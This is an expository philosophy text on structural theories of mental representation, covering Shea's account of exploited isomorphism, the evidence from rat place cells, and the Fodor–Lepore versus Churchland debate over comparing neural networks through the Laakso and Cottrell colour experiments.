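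If we already know that the structure is about this road, we can use the irregular spacing of the towns to work out which vehicle goes with which town, but the spacing doesn't establish that the structure is about this road. Four towns in Peru might have the same spacing, and so might four trains that leave at 12:00, 12:10, 12:30 and 13:00. Accidental matches like these become rarer as a structure grows more detailed, but detail doesn't remove matches that have a common source. A detailed map of an island matches the island, an aerial photograph of it and every other accurate map of it.

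### Causal links to the world

Another remedy is to link some of the vehicles causally to the world. Suppose the value 1 becomes active when and only when the device is in P. If this link makes 1 stand for P, the reflected assignment is ruled out. The distances then fix the rest, since Q is the only town 20 km from P, R the only one 40 km away and S the only one 60 km away. The other three vehicles get their content without causal links of their own, which could explain how a system represents places it has never visited.

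The number of links needed depends on the structure. With five equally spaced towns, a link to the middle one would not rule out the reflection, because reflection leaves the middle town in place. On a flat map where only distances count, fixing the correspondence takes three linked points that do not lie on one line.

Causal links also exclude the towns in Peru and the trains, which have no effect on the device. But a causal link alone does not make the value 1 stand for the town P rather than for an image of it in a camera. The town affects the device through light from its buildings and the camera image, and the value tracks each of these as reliably as it tracks the town. The causal link also does not explain error. If fog makes the device activate the value 1 in Q, we want to say that it has mistaken Q for P. But if the value stands for whatever activates it, it stands for *P, or Q in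 fog*, and the device has made no mistake. And if each vehicle's own causal link determines what it stands for, the correspondence is not needed to do so.

*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every causal theory of perception. The paper is about perception and the judgements we base on it. The challenge seems less serious for a theory of what inner states represent, because a town can affect a device whether or not the device or anyone else knows it.

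### How can a representation be wrong?

Structural theories of representation, like causal ones, have trouble explaining error. The second device in the first four-towns example has the values 2, 3, 4 and 9, which put town C in the wrong place. But those values exactly fit another possible road, with towns at 0, 10, 20 and 70 km. If a representation is about whatever fits its structure, the device is accurately mapping that other road rather than misrepresenting this one. Allowing approximate matches does not solve this, because the other road will always fit better.

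Robert Cummins addressed this in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) by distinguishing a representation's content from its target. The content is what the representation represents, which Cummins held is determined by its structure. The target is what the system is supposed to represent on a particular occasion. Error is a mismatch between the two. The second device's content is a road with gaps in the proportions 1, 1 and 5, but its target is the road with gaps in the proportions 1, 2 and 3, so it is wrong. The same map can be accurate when a walker uses it on one island and inaccurate on another.

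This makes error possible, but it requires an explanation of what gives a representation its target. Cummins explains the target by function, which the correspondence does not determine. A part of the system has the function of representing a certain thing, such as the road ahead, whatever structure it produces.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan also combines isomorphism with function. A honeybee that has found nectar dances at an angle to the vertical that corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun. Turning the dance by 10 degrees turns the corresponding direction by 10 degrees. Millikan treats this isomorphism as the basic representing relation and uses function to explain error. Dances helped bees survive when there was nectar in the corresponding direction, so a dance that sends them where there is none is a mistake.

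Shea argues that function alone fixes content in Millikan's theory. Once the function of bees' dances has assigned a direction to each dance, an isomorphism between dances and directions must exist, so requiring one adds nothing. The structure matters more for new cases. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, but the general rule still gives that dance a direction. Shea therefore takes the isomorphism to hold between possible dances and possible locations of nectar, including locations that have no nectar.

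Possible arrangements might also help with pictures of things that don't exist, such as unicorns, where there is nothing for the parts of the picture to correspond to. According to Kortbein's notes on *Languages of Art*, Goodman dealt with this problem by treating "unicorn-picture" as a name for a kind of picture, like "desk" for a kind of furniture, rather than as a description of a relation between a picture and a unicorn.

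### Why theorists turn to use

Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* lists many recent theorists who require a system to use a structural correspondence to accomplish some task. They include O'Brien and Opie, Swoyer, and Shea, who ties use to an explanation of the system's success.

Requiring that a system use the correspondence solves several problems that the other repairs leave open. The relation we defined among the teaspoon, the bus ticket, the pigeon and the Moon has no effect on anything, so no system could use it to navigate. Mass can have effects, but no system uses the masses of those four objects to travel along the road. Use also runs in one direction, since a device that steers by its inner values uses them to deal with the towns, and the towns do not use the device. If the device is steering along this road, a poor match can make it miss a town, even if its values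 fit another road well.

A loose condition on use still counts very simple cases as representation. Artiga considers a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when it detects the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the background noise. Then a relation between the cell's two states corresponds to a relation between the two kinds of sound, and the cricket escapes because each state occurs at the right time. But the cricket responds to each state separately and doesn't use the relation between them. By contrast, someone who travels from Paris to Berlin with a map uses the distances and connections between the dots as well as the dots themselves. Artiga therefore considers a stricter definition, which requires the system's success to depend on its use of the relations among the vehicles.

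## What does Shea add, and does the rat's map of space meet his conditions?

Nicholas Shea first proposed his version of the requirement of use in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). He noted that many clear isomorphisms play no part in how a system uses its representations, and argued that an isomorphism can help fix content only if the system uses it. In his book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he developed this argument into a theory with exact conditions.

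Shea's main example is a rat that has found food in one part of a box and can return to it from many starting points and by many routes. He thinks the rat relies on a structural correspondence between cells in its brain and places in the box. Whether he is right depends partly on his definitions and partly on what the cells do.

### Task functions

Shea wants a theory that accounts for a familiar kind of explanation, in which correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. He therefore has to specify which outcomes count as successes without mentioning representation, or the theory would be circular. He calls these outcomes task functions. An outcome qualifies if the system produces it robustly and a process of the right kind has stabilised it.

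A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of inputs and across a range of relevant external conditions. For example, a person reaching for a target will still touch it if an experimenter secretly moves it during one of the person's rapid eye movements. A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this doesn't count as robust because the ball shakes in the same way whatever happens to it.

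Stabilisation concerns the past. The system behaves as it does now partly because the same type of outcome had certain effects before. Shea allows three processes:

- **Natural selection.** Producing the outcome helped systems of this kind to survive or reproduce.
- **Learning from feedback.** People who put on goggles that shift the whole scene by 15 degrees miss what they reach for, but over a series of trials they learn to hit it again.
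- **Survival of the individual.** A bacterium that tumbles in a new direction when it detects more of a harmful chemical has stayed alive partly by doing so, which is one reason why it is still there to tumble.

A shorter definition was available. The philosopher Larry Wright had proposed, roughly, that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. But a leaking gas hose meets this definition if its gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. Shea prefers a list because the three processes on it tend to occur together with robust behaviour, and with inner workings that keep track of the world. He argues that this cluster is what makes representation worth talking about. (He also counts what a designer intends a machine to do, but sets this aside because it depends on what is in the designer's mind.)

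The three processes do not always occur together. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a task function through learning, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival. Returning to food is a simpler case, because the rat does it robustly, the food rewarded earlier visits, and eating kept the rat alive.

### When does a system exploit a correspondence?

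In the example of the four towns, a structural correspondence matched an inner relation V to an outer relation H. Shea calls such a correspondence exploitable by a system if it meets two more conditions:

1. Processing in the system responds systematically to V.
2. H, and the items it relates, are significant for the system.

We can call the first condition causal sensitivity. "Systematically" means that V has the same kind of effect whichever vehicles it holds between. For example, if V is a delay between the firing of two cells, delays of one, two and three milliseconds should affect later processing in an orderly way. Significance depends on the system's task functions, so distances between places are significant for a rat that has to get back to its food.

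A system may have an exploitable correspondence and never use it. Shea therefore defines an *unmediated explanatory* structural correspondence, which must be exploitable and must also help explain how the system performs its task functions. The explanation must be in terms of an algorithm that the vehicles and V carry out. "Unmediated" means that H must not explain success merely because it correlates with some other relation. Suppose the relation among a rat's cells matched differences in brightness between places even better than it matched distances. Brightness could explain the rat's arrival at the food only because it varied with distance, so Shea would still say that the cells represent distance. His requirement ensures success relevance, which means that success must depend on how well the inner relation matches this particular outer one.

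When these conditions are met, V's holding between two vehicles represents that H holds between the corresponding items. Shea offers the conditions as sufficient for content, and he thinks correlations can also give rise to content if a system exploits them.

### Place cells and the shortest way to food

A place cell is a nerve cell in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fires when the animal is in a particular place. John O'Keefe and Neil Burgess published maps of the activity of 32 such cells in a rat moving freely around a square arena. One cell fired only in the top right corner, as seen from above, and another only halfway down the left side. Together, the cells accurately indicate where the rat is.

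Cells that each fire at a particular place do not by themselves form a map. A rat could learn to pull a lever whenever its top-right cell fires, and that cell's relations to other cells would not matter. Shea focuses on co-activation, in which one cell's firing sets off another's, rather than on the cells' positions in the hippocampus, which do not match the layout of the arena. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, probably because they fire in close succession as the rat explores, which strengthens the connections between them.

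Co-activation can be seen when the rat is resting or asleep, because its place cells then fire in sequences that do not follow its current position. Some of these sequences, which neuroscientists call replay, correspond to routes the rat has taken before. Others, which Shea calls preplay, occur before the rat moves and correspond to the route it is about to take.

The simplest account of how this could help is that the brain runs through several sequences that end at the food and picks the one that finishes soonest. In most models, activity instead spreads through all the cells at once. Suppose a rat at its nest can reach food via a rock, or via a log and then a stump.

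1. The cell for the food becomes active.
2. It activates the cells for the rock and the stump, which are next to the food.
3. The rock cell activates the nest cell, while the stump cell activates the log cell.
4. The signal has now reached the nest cell by way of the rock cell, so the rat heads for the rock.

The procedure finds the shorter route because cells that activate each other correspond to places that are close together. If the food cell also had a stray connection to the log cell, the signal would reach the nest cell from the log and the rock at the same time, and the rat might take the longer route. The mismatch between the cells' connections and the distances between places would explain the rat's mistake.

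No brain matches distances exactly, so Shea lets a correspondence hold approximately. It is then unclear whether a given delay between two cells represents that two places are 12.4 cm apart or only that they are quite close. Shea favours the mapping whose past accuracy best fits how often the behaviour succeeded, and he accepts that several slightly different mappings may do equally well.

The outer relation may not be straight-line distance. In an experiment reported in *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template*, rats ran in near-darkness along a track whose shape could change. The firing of their place cells reflected which parts of the track were adjacent much better than it reflected the track's two-dimensional shape. This seems compatible with Shea's account. A rat that has to go around obstacles needs to know which places it can step between, and the number of steps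 still measures the length of a path. The finding would be a greater problem for the account if the rat were planning a shortcut over ground it had never crossed.

### Do rats choose routes this way?

The steps above come from models, but Shea also cites recordings of sequences that occurred before rats moved. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found in 2013 that the sequences led to places where the rats had found rewards before. Freyja Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reported in 2015 that sequences also led to a place where the rats had seen food but had not reached it.

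These findings connect the sequences with the rat's goals, but a rat might choose its route by some other means, and the sequence might only accompany the choice. Better evidence would be that rats choose worse or different routes when the sequences are disrupted or altered. The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that there is little evidence that replay or preplay causes navigation. Shea (2021) agreed in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Author's Reply* that the evidence is "not yet conclusive", though he thought that a 2020 experiment on people by Liu and colleagues gave some support to his view.

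Shea also considered an alternative, the successor representation, which stores, for each place, how often the animal visits other places soon afterwards. An animal could use it to choose its next step without running through routes. Shea replied that the brain would still be computing with inner states to perform a task, so there would still be representation. That is a fair defence of representation in general, but it does not support the claim that co-activation represents closeness.

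Two years later, Parra-Barrero and colleagues (2023), in *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience*, wrote that understanding of how place cells drive behaviour was still limited. They also pointed out that an animal can reach a goal by following a familiar route or heading for a landmark, so a rat's reaching its food is weak evidence that it used a map.

A cell's response to place also doesn't show that the animal navigates with it. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* describes artificial neural networks in which most units responded strongly to location in a virtual environment, and argues that such units have no special role in spatial tasks. One reviewer thought this conclusion was too strong because the networks differ greatly from real brains. On present evidence, the rat's hippocampus has a correspondence that the rat could exploit, but whether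 the rat does exploit it remains a hypothesis, though a good one.

### What the conditions exclude

Shea remarks that processing in the hippocampus is not sensitive to the colour of the cells. Suppose a rat's place cells differed slightly in colour, and the closer two places were, the more similar their cells' colours were. The colours would then match the distances between places, which are significant for the rat. But nothing in its brain responds to the colour of a cell, so the match could not help the rat find anything, and the colours would represent nothing.

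In the primary visual cortex, cells that respond to neighbouring parts of the retina lie next to each other. On Shea's account, this layout is an exploitable correspondence only if later processing is sensitive to it, and neuroscientists disagree about whether it is.

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher above the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that matches *is higher than*. But the monkeys react to the sound of each call without comparing it with the others, so they don't use this correspondence.

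Shea requires V to exist independently of how later processes treat the vehicles, so the listeners' reactions can't supply the relation in such cases. Randy Gallistel, who also bases representation on an isomorphism that the animal uses, allows an "interpretive code" to create the match. Shea thinks this lets arbitrary relations back in. A brain could contain something like a table that lists an action for each symbol, and we could then call two symbols related because they lead to similar actions.

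A toy car invented by Robert Cummins shows that whether a system exploits a correspondence depends on how it works inside. The car carries a card with a slot, and a pin that moves along the slot steers the wheels. The bends in the slot match the bends in a track. The car has no sensor for the track, but as it rolls forward, its axle moves the pin a corresponding distance along the card, and the slot steers the car through the next bend. Distances on the card stand in for distances on the track, so if someone has designed the car to reach the end, it exploits the correspondence between them. Suppose instead that a sensor constantly detected where the car was and put the pin at the matching point. The car would steer in exactly the same way, but it would not use the correspondence between distances.

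A brain can also use a relation between two vehicles that doesn't represent a relation between the things those vehicles represent. When someone looks at a nearby object, her eyes turn inwards. If one cell's firing rate represents the angle of her left eye and another's represents the angle of her right, the difference between the rates indicates how far away the object is, and her brain may use that difference to guide her hand. But the difference represents the object's distance, which is not a relation between the angles of her eyes, so this is not a structural representation.

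### Similarities and causes

Shea's second example returns to second-order isomorphism. In 2014 Ian Charest and colleagues found that a person's distinctive judgments of how similar objects are can be predicted from the similarities among activity patterns in that person's own brain. Shea infers that people probably judge similarity using the distance between two patterns in activation space. He warns that such distances may exist, and may even predict reaction times, without any process that compares them.

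In an experiment by Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues, people learned about silhouettes of birds that varied in neck and leg length, and then had to change one silhouette into another. In brain scans, the distances between patterns corresponded to the distances between birds in the two-dimensional space of neck and leg length. The feedback people received determined which similarities they had to get right. This gives Shea an answer to Hahn and Chater's complaint that objects have no similarity apart from a point of view. The relevant similarity is the one on which success at the task depends.

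His third example concerns the causal structure of a task. Quentin Huys and colleagues had people move between six boxes by pressing a left or a right button, three to five times in a row. Each press won or lost money, depending on the box and the button. In box 1, for instance, left paid 140 pence and right paid 20. The participants never saw a diagram and had to learn the connections by trial and error.

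The researchers compared several models of how people calculated their choices. They found good evidence that people evaluated whole sequences in advance, but tended to stop evaluating a sequence that began with a large loss. From box 3, for example, the best three presses lost 70 pence, lost another 20 and then won 140, a net gain of 50, but people usually did not look beyond the first loss.

If the brain state for one box tends to set off the states for the boxes a person can reach from it, the order of the states matches the causal structure of the task, and she can plan by running through them. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues found suggestive evidence in another task, in which people learned sequences of six images. At rest, their brain activity returned to the states for those images in a way that reflected the images' order. Nobody has shown that people plan their way through the boxes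 like this, and Shea presents the example only as a possibility.

### A test for which match matters

When there are several candidate correspondences, Shea suggests asking how the system's chance of success would change if each one were more or less accurate. The best candidate is the one for which greater accuracy would most increase that chance and lower accuracy would most reduce it.

The distances between brain patterns in the bird experiment might match distances in the full two-dimensional space of neck and leg lengths, differences in leg length alone, or differences in overall picture size. A closer match to leg length would help a person reach the target silhouette, but a closer match to both dimensions would help more. A closer match to picture size would make almost no difference and might even do harm. So the test favours the two-dimensional space.

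Shea's test can favour a less accurate match over a more accurate one. Prey animals often dart away from noises when no predator is near, so a state that triggers this reaction matches noises better than it matches predators. But the presence of a predator decides whether darting away saves the animal. Shea describes the test as rough and says it may be of little practical use in some cases. It also has to follow a causal explanation of the system's success. Otherwise, brightness might pass the test in an environment where it varied closely with distance.

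### Three ways to use place cells

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp accepts much of this theory but doubts that Shea has shown that the rat has a map. In her review, *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea* (2021), she describes three systems that could each use the same place cells to find the rat a short route.

- System 1 keeps a list of pairs of places between which the rat has travelled. It joins pairs into routes, labels each route with the number of pairs in it, and picks the route with the smallest number.
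- System 2 replays sequences of place cells from earlier journeys and joins parts of them together. It measures how long each sequence lasts and picks the shortest.
- System 3 lets activity spread from the cell for the starting point to every connected cell until it reaches the goal. It then switches off the cells that lead nowhere, and the rat follows those that remain.

A paper map represents all its spatial relations together. Moving the dot for the harbour changes its distance from every other dot at once, whereas somebody correcting a list of distances could change one and forget the rest. Camp thinks that only System 3 is robustly map-like in this way. Systems 1 and 2 may miss a route or copy one incorrectly, which System 3 cannot do, but they also produce a separate record of each route, which the rat might reuse for something else.

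Shea replied that System 1 does not fit his claim about place cells. Co-activation may have helped to build its list, but the system then uses the list rather than co-activation. System 2 does use co-activation to represent closeness, so it contains structural representations. He agreed that it would not deserve the name "cognitive map", whereas System 3 would. He thus separates the claim that the rat has structural representations from the claim that it has a map. Models in which activity spreads through the whole array support System 3, but Shea concedes that the recordings of sequences he cites are also compatible with much simpler arrangements.

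### Organised families of representations

Structural representations, in which a relation between vehicles itself carries content, also differ from representations that are merely organized. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* (2023), Shea uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's term "organized" for a family of representations in which similar vehicles carry similar contents because a single rule covers the whole family. In a honeybee's dance, for example, more waggles mean that the nectar is further away.

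The lantern signal in the story of Paul Revere was neither. One lantern meant that the British army was coming by land and two meant by sea, but two lanterns did not stand for more of anything than one did. The signals would have been organised if the brightness of a lantern had indicated the size of the army.

| System | Do similar vehicles carry similar contents under one rule? | Does a relation between vehicles carry content? |
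|---|---|---|
| Paul Revere's lanterns | No | No |
| Honeybee dances | Yes | No |
| Firing rates that represent number | Yes | No |
| Sequences of place cells, if rats plan with them | Yes | Yes |

Bees react to each dance they watch without comparing it with others, so the relation between dances has no effect on where they fly. The same goes for a thermometer, which shows one temperature at a time. Maley would call a liquid thermometer a structural representation, but by Shea's definition it is only organised.

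Organisation is still useful because one mechanism can deal with many distances, and a slightly wrong dance sends bees to roughly the right place. Shea adds that organised families make some computations easy. Suppose each cell fires ten times a second for every object it represents. If one cell fires 20 times a second and another fires 30, a third cell that adds their rates will fire 50 times a second, and so represent five objects. The brain has added two and three, although the relation between the first two cells represents nothing.

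### Does content depend on the past?

Robert Rupert objects to the role this theory gives to success. In *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function* (2021), he argues that cognitive science sets out to explain departures from the null hypothesis, the assumption that two things are unrelated. On that assumption, what people read should be unrelated to how they later answer questions about it. The two are in fact related, and psychologists want to know what produces the relation, whether or not the answers are correct. He adds that psychologists explain many things that are hardly successes or failures, such as ruffling a loved one's hair, or writing "lamp" in a list of furniture after glimpsing the word "stamp" without noticing it.

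Shea answers that he wants to identify the cases in which correct representation explains success, and to build a theory of content from them. He never meant to say what all of cognitive science explains. The "stamp" case depends on the form of the words rather than on their meaning, so it does not count against him. He also denies that success has to be good, since a stabbing can be successful.

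Rupert's objection does little to weaken the rat example, because returning to food is a clear success. It is more serious for anyone who hopes to extend the theory to all human thought, though Shea himself leaves beliefs, desires and conscious states aside.

More strangely, the reliance on history means that an exact duplicate of a rat could fail Shea's condition. Philosophers often discuss a "swampman", an exact duplicate of a human being that comes into existence by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. A swamp rat would have the same place cells as a real rat, with the same connections between them, and in the same box it would take the same route to the food. But it would have no past and therefore no task functions, so by Shea's condition its cells would not yet represent anything.

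Shea accepts this for simple systems and argues that it is the right result. He compares two systems that come about by chance. Catcher reaches out and catches moving objects. Misser just as reliably reaches slightly to one side, so the objects bounce off the edge of its hand. If we count whatever a system reliably does as success, both are successful. Worse, if an accident turned Catcher into Misser, its new behaviour would count as a new success, even though we want to be able to say that something has gone wrong. A guided missile that reliably lands a kilometre north of its target is still in error.

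The necessary history can be very short. Once the swamp rat has found food somewhere and learned from it, or survived by eating it, returning to that place can become a task function. Shea also leaves open whether a swamp human might have thoughts from the start, since conscious thought may get its content in some other way.

Ruth Millikan, another defender of historical theories, answers that a swampman does not belong to the human species, which is a historical kind, so we have no right to expect what is true of humans to be true of him. Shea points out that a swampman would fall off a cliff just as a human would, so Millikan still has to explain why facts about content should depend on species when facts about falling do not.

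Shea answers that content helps explain behaviour because of the cluster of robust outcomes, stabilising processes and inner workings, and that the swamp rat lacks part of this cluster. But the missing part makes no difference to how the rat finds the food. The match between its cells and the places in the box explains its first journey just as well as its tenth. Rupert would treat history as one variable among several and ask how much it helps to predict behaviour. If we already know everything about the present state of the swamp rat and the box, the rat's history adds nothing to the prediction. It matters only if we also want to say that the rat was supposed to reach the food.

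## Can two neural networks with different units share the same content?

No two rats have the same brain cells, but two rats in the same box may both represent the corner where the food is. A theory of representation has to explain what their different cells have in common. Philosophers argued about this problem through much of the 1990s, using artificial neural networks as their test case. One network may have three hidden units (units between the input and output layers), while another has ten. Even networks of the same size that learn the same task usually end up with quite different weights.

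### Meaning as a position in activation space

In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a concept is a position or region in a network's activation space, and that two concepts are alike in meaning to the degree that their positions are close. This view became known as state-space semantics. Churchland later illustrated it with a space for faces, which has a dimension for each feature that affects how similar two faces look, such as the width of the nose. He drew the space with three dimensions but thought that people's coding space for faces probably has at least twenty.

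In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) cite some evidence for this view. Different people largely agree about which things are similar, and they identify a word faster if a related word has just come before it. Distances in a shared kind of space would explain both.

The view also seemed likely to avoid an old problem about sameness of meaning. Two people rarely share all their beliefs about dogs. To establish that they have the same concept of a dog, we would have to separate the beliefs that belong to the concept from those that don't, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can do this. We wouldn't need to if it were enough for the two concepts to be similar.

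### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* that closeness makes sense only within a single space. Before we can compare your concept with mine, we need to know that our spaces are the same, which requires that they have the same dimensions. But the dimensions stand for properties, such as the width of a nose, so we must already know that one of your dimensions means the same as one of mine. In a passage that Laakso and Cottrell quote, they called this "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

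Fodor and Lepore set out the difficulty more fully in a later paper, *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). They point out that distances depend entirely on which dimensions we choose. If we replace the width of a face's nose with the weight of its owner, distances in the space will no longer predict which faces look alike. It is also not obvious why we should locate apples in a space of colours rather than red in a space of fruits.

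Fodor and Lepore also asked what gives the dimensions their content. If the concept of a dog gets its content from its position on a dimension of size, the dimension of size can't get its content from its relation to dogs. Placing the dimension in a further space raises the same question about the dimensions of that space. Churchland could answer that the dimensions get their content from causal links to the world. Fodor and Lepore replied that a causal link to dogs could then give the concept of a dog its content directly, and its position in the space wouldn't be needed to explain that content.

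In their example, one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space therefore has a dimension, closeness to Guadalajara, that the second person's lacks. State-space semantics gives no measure of how similar the two people's concepts of Nebraska are.

Fodor and Lepore doubted that similarity of meaning would be much use even if someone could define it. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one, but an animal needs to tell them apart. Things are always similar in some respect, and explanations of behaviour depend on which respect.

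### Comparing distances instead of positions

Aarre Laakso, a philosopher, and Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist, proposed a way to compare two networks without naming any dimensions. It has three steps:

1. Show both networks the same inputs, and record the activations of their hidden units.
2. In each network, calculate the distance in activation space between every pair of inputs.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

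The correlation is 1 if one list is a scaled-up copy of the other, and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated. Here is an invented example with three colours, network X with two hidden units, and network Y with three hidden units.

| Colour shown | Activations in X | Activations in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 8, 0) |
| Yellow | (3, 0) | (6, 14, 3) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (4, 0, 8) |

We can't compare the position of red in X with its position in Y, because one is a list of two numbers and the other a list of three. But the distances from red to yellow, red to blue and yellow to blue are 3, 4 and 5 in X, and 9, 12 and 15 in Y. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Both networks arrange the colours in a triangle of the same shape. Y's triangle is three times as large and tilted in its space, but neither difference affects the correlation.

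This is second-order isomorphism between two networks, whereas Shepard and Chipman looked for it between a person's inner states and a set of objects.

### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that learned to sort colours. They had 627 colour samples, each with measurements of its light at 61 points across the visible spectrum. Each network had five output units, one each for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The researchers gave the samples to different networks in different codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

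- The "real" encoding used 12 of the measurements, each scaled to a number between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding turned the same 12 measurements into 96 ones and zeros.
- The Gaussian encoding used five units for each measurement, and the units nearest the measured value were the most active.
- The sequential encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit.

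A sample's number doesn't measure its light, but it still helped the networks somewhat because the samples were listed in order of colour. For example, the first 115 were red and the next 120 were yellow.

In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units on each encoding, starting from different random weights. In the second, they varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10 and used two encodings, the full set of 61 measurements and a variant of the sequential code. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The table gives the main results for the others.

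| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights (first experiment) | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian encodings with one another (first experiment) | Above 0.8 |
| Light measurements, 3 to 10 hidden units (second experiment) | 0.93 on average |
| Sequential code, 3 to 10 hidden units (second experiment) | 0.93 on average |
| Light measurements with sequential code (second experiment) | About 0.3 |

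The result for different numbers of hidden units is strong because training rearranged the colours in much the same way in networks of different sizes. The distances between hidden activations had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the distances between the light measurements, so the networks had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs.

The result for different encodings is weaker than it looks because the real and Gaussian inputs were already almost perfectly correlated before training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential inputs were very different from the rest. Networks that used them agreed less with the others in the first experiment, and in the second the correlation fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely cause.

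They published a fuller version of the work in 2000. According to Nicholas Shea's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), they compared the rank order of the distances rather than the distances themselves, and every pair of trained networks now agreed closely, except those with fewer than three hidden units.

All the networks also had to sort the samples into the same five categories, which could explain much of their agreement. In principle, training could move all the reds to one point, all the yellows to another and so on, with the five points equally far apart (which takes at least four hidden units). Any two such networks would have a correlation of 1, even though neither would place orange-reds closer to the yellows than bluish reds. The real networks did not go that far, but Shea suggests that their hidden layers mostly formed a rough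 version of the five output categories. The high correlations may therefore reflect these shared categories more than a shared detailed representation of colour.

### Churchland's answer

Churchland called the result "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore in a 1998 paper, *Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity*. He also changed his theory. In the new version, a point gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. Previously, he had used its position relative to the axes of the space, each of which is the activation of one unit.

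He argued that a shape can be the same in spaces with different numbers of dimensions. A triangle on a sheet of paper keeps its shape when we tilt the sheet in a room, even though a point on the sheet needs two coordinates and a point in the room needs three. Similarly, we can compare a flat arrangement of points in a large network with one in a small network, even if the first lies at an angle to all of the large network's axes.

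This seems to answer the claim that two spaces can be compared only if they have the same dimensions. It also allows for sameness of meaning. Shea points out that a correlation of exactly 1 would count as identity on Laakso and Cottrell's measure, even if two separately trained networks never reach it in practice.

### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a semantic space, such as the space of faces, each dimension is a property that something can have to some degree. In a neural space, each dimension is the activity of a neuron or unit. Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, but Laakso and Cottrell had shown how systems with different numbers of units can be in similar physical states. Fodor and Lepore argued that this has nothing in particular to do with meaning. We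 can ask in the same way how vacuum tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers.

Churchland therefore needed a further argument that states with the same geometry have the same content. A network that sorts recordings of a bell, a drum and a flute could have distances of 3, 4 and 5 between its activation patterns, the same distances as in network X, which sorts colours.

Laakso and Cottrell avoided such matches because they labelled each point with the input that had produced it. The labels, rather than the distances, connect the points to colours. Churchland's revised theory includes this connection as a causal relation to the environment, but that raises Fodor and Lepore's earlier question of what the distances add. One possible answer, discussed earlier, is that if only some vehicles have causal links, their distances to the others can fix what the others stand for. The colour experiment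 doesn't support this answer, because an input produced every point that Laakso and Cottrell compared.

Fodor and Lepore also tried to show that concepts can differ even when the geometry matches. Suppose your concept of a rock depends on hardness, colour and weight. Mine has the same position on those three dimensions, but my space has a fourth for how animate things are, and I think rocks are more animate than turtles. Our concepts of a rock surely differ, although your space fits inside mine. This is a good objection to the idea that fitting one space inside another preserves content, but it is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's measure. If I think of rocks as animate, my point for rocks should lie nearer to my points for animals than your point for rocks does to yours, which would lower the correlation.

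In another of their examples, a pattern of activity in a few neurons has the function of making an animal flee. If the same neurons were part of a larger brain with other connections, the same pattern might do something else, or nothing. Comparing distances within a layer doesn't measure what the rest of the system does with the pattern. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues have since raised the related problem that researchers can draw wrong conclusions about mechanisms from comparisons between brains and networks.

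Differences in what each system has learned are also a problem. All the colour networks learned from the same samples, whereas people learn about dogs from different dogs. In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, Calvo Garzón argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations can't help Churchland here. According to Shea, Calvo Garzón argues, among other things, that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange their points differently. The person who has heard of Guadalajara and the person who hasn't are an example.

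Laakso and Cottrell showed that researchers can compare networks with different units, and Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini cite their work as a forerunner of the method that neuroscientists now use to compare brains with models. But I think Fodor and Lepore were right that a match between two networks doesn't establish what either of them represents. Establishing that requires a theory of how a network's states relate to the world.

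### Resemblance to the task domain

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie look for the match between the network and the things it deals with. *How do connectionist networks compute?* (O'Brien and Opie, 2006) responds to critics who doubt that networks compute at all. A network doesn't have the rules for handling symbols that a conventional computer follows, so someone might describe it as a device that merely turns one pattern of numbers into another.

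O'Brien and Opie try to explain how networks compute in terms of what their connection weights represent, and they support this by analysing the weights of several simulated networks. They think a trained network succeeds because its internal structure resembles the structure of its task domain, the things and relations the task is about. The weights determine how the activation patterns are arranged. In a network that deals with colours, for example, training could set the weights so that similar colours produce nearby patterns. The network would then tend to treat similar colours alike, without needing a symbol for any colour. In *Radical Connectionism*, O'Brien and Opie extend the idea to abstract thought, which they think also uses activation patterns rather than an inner language.

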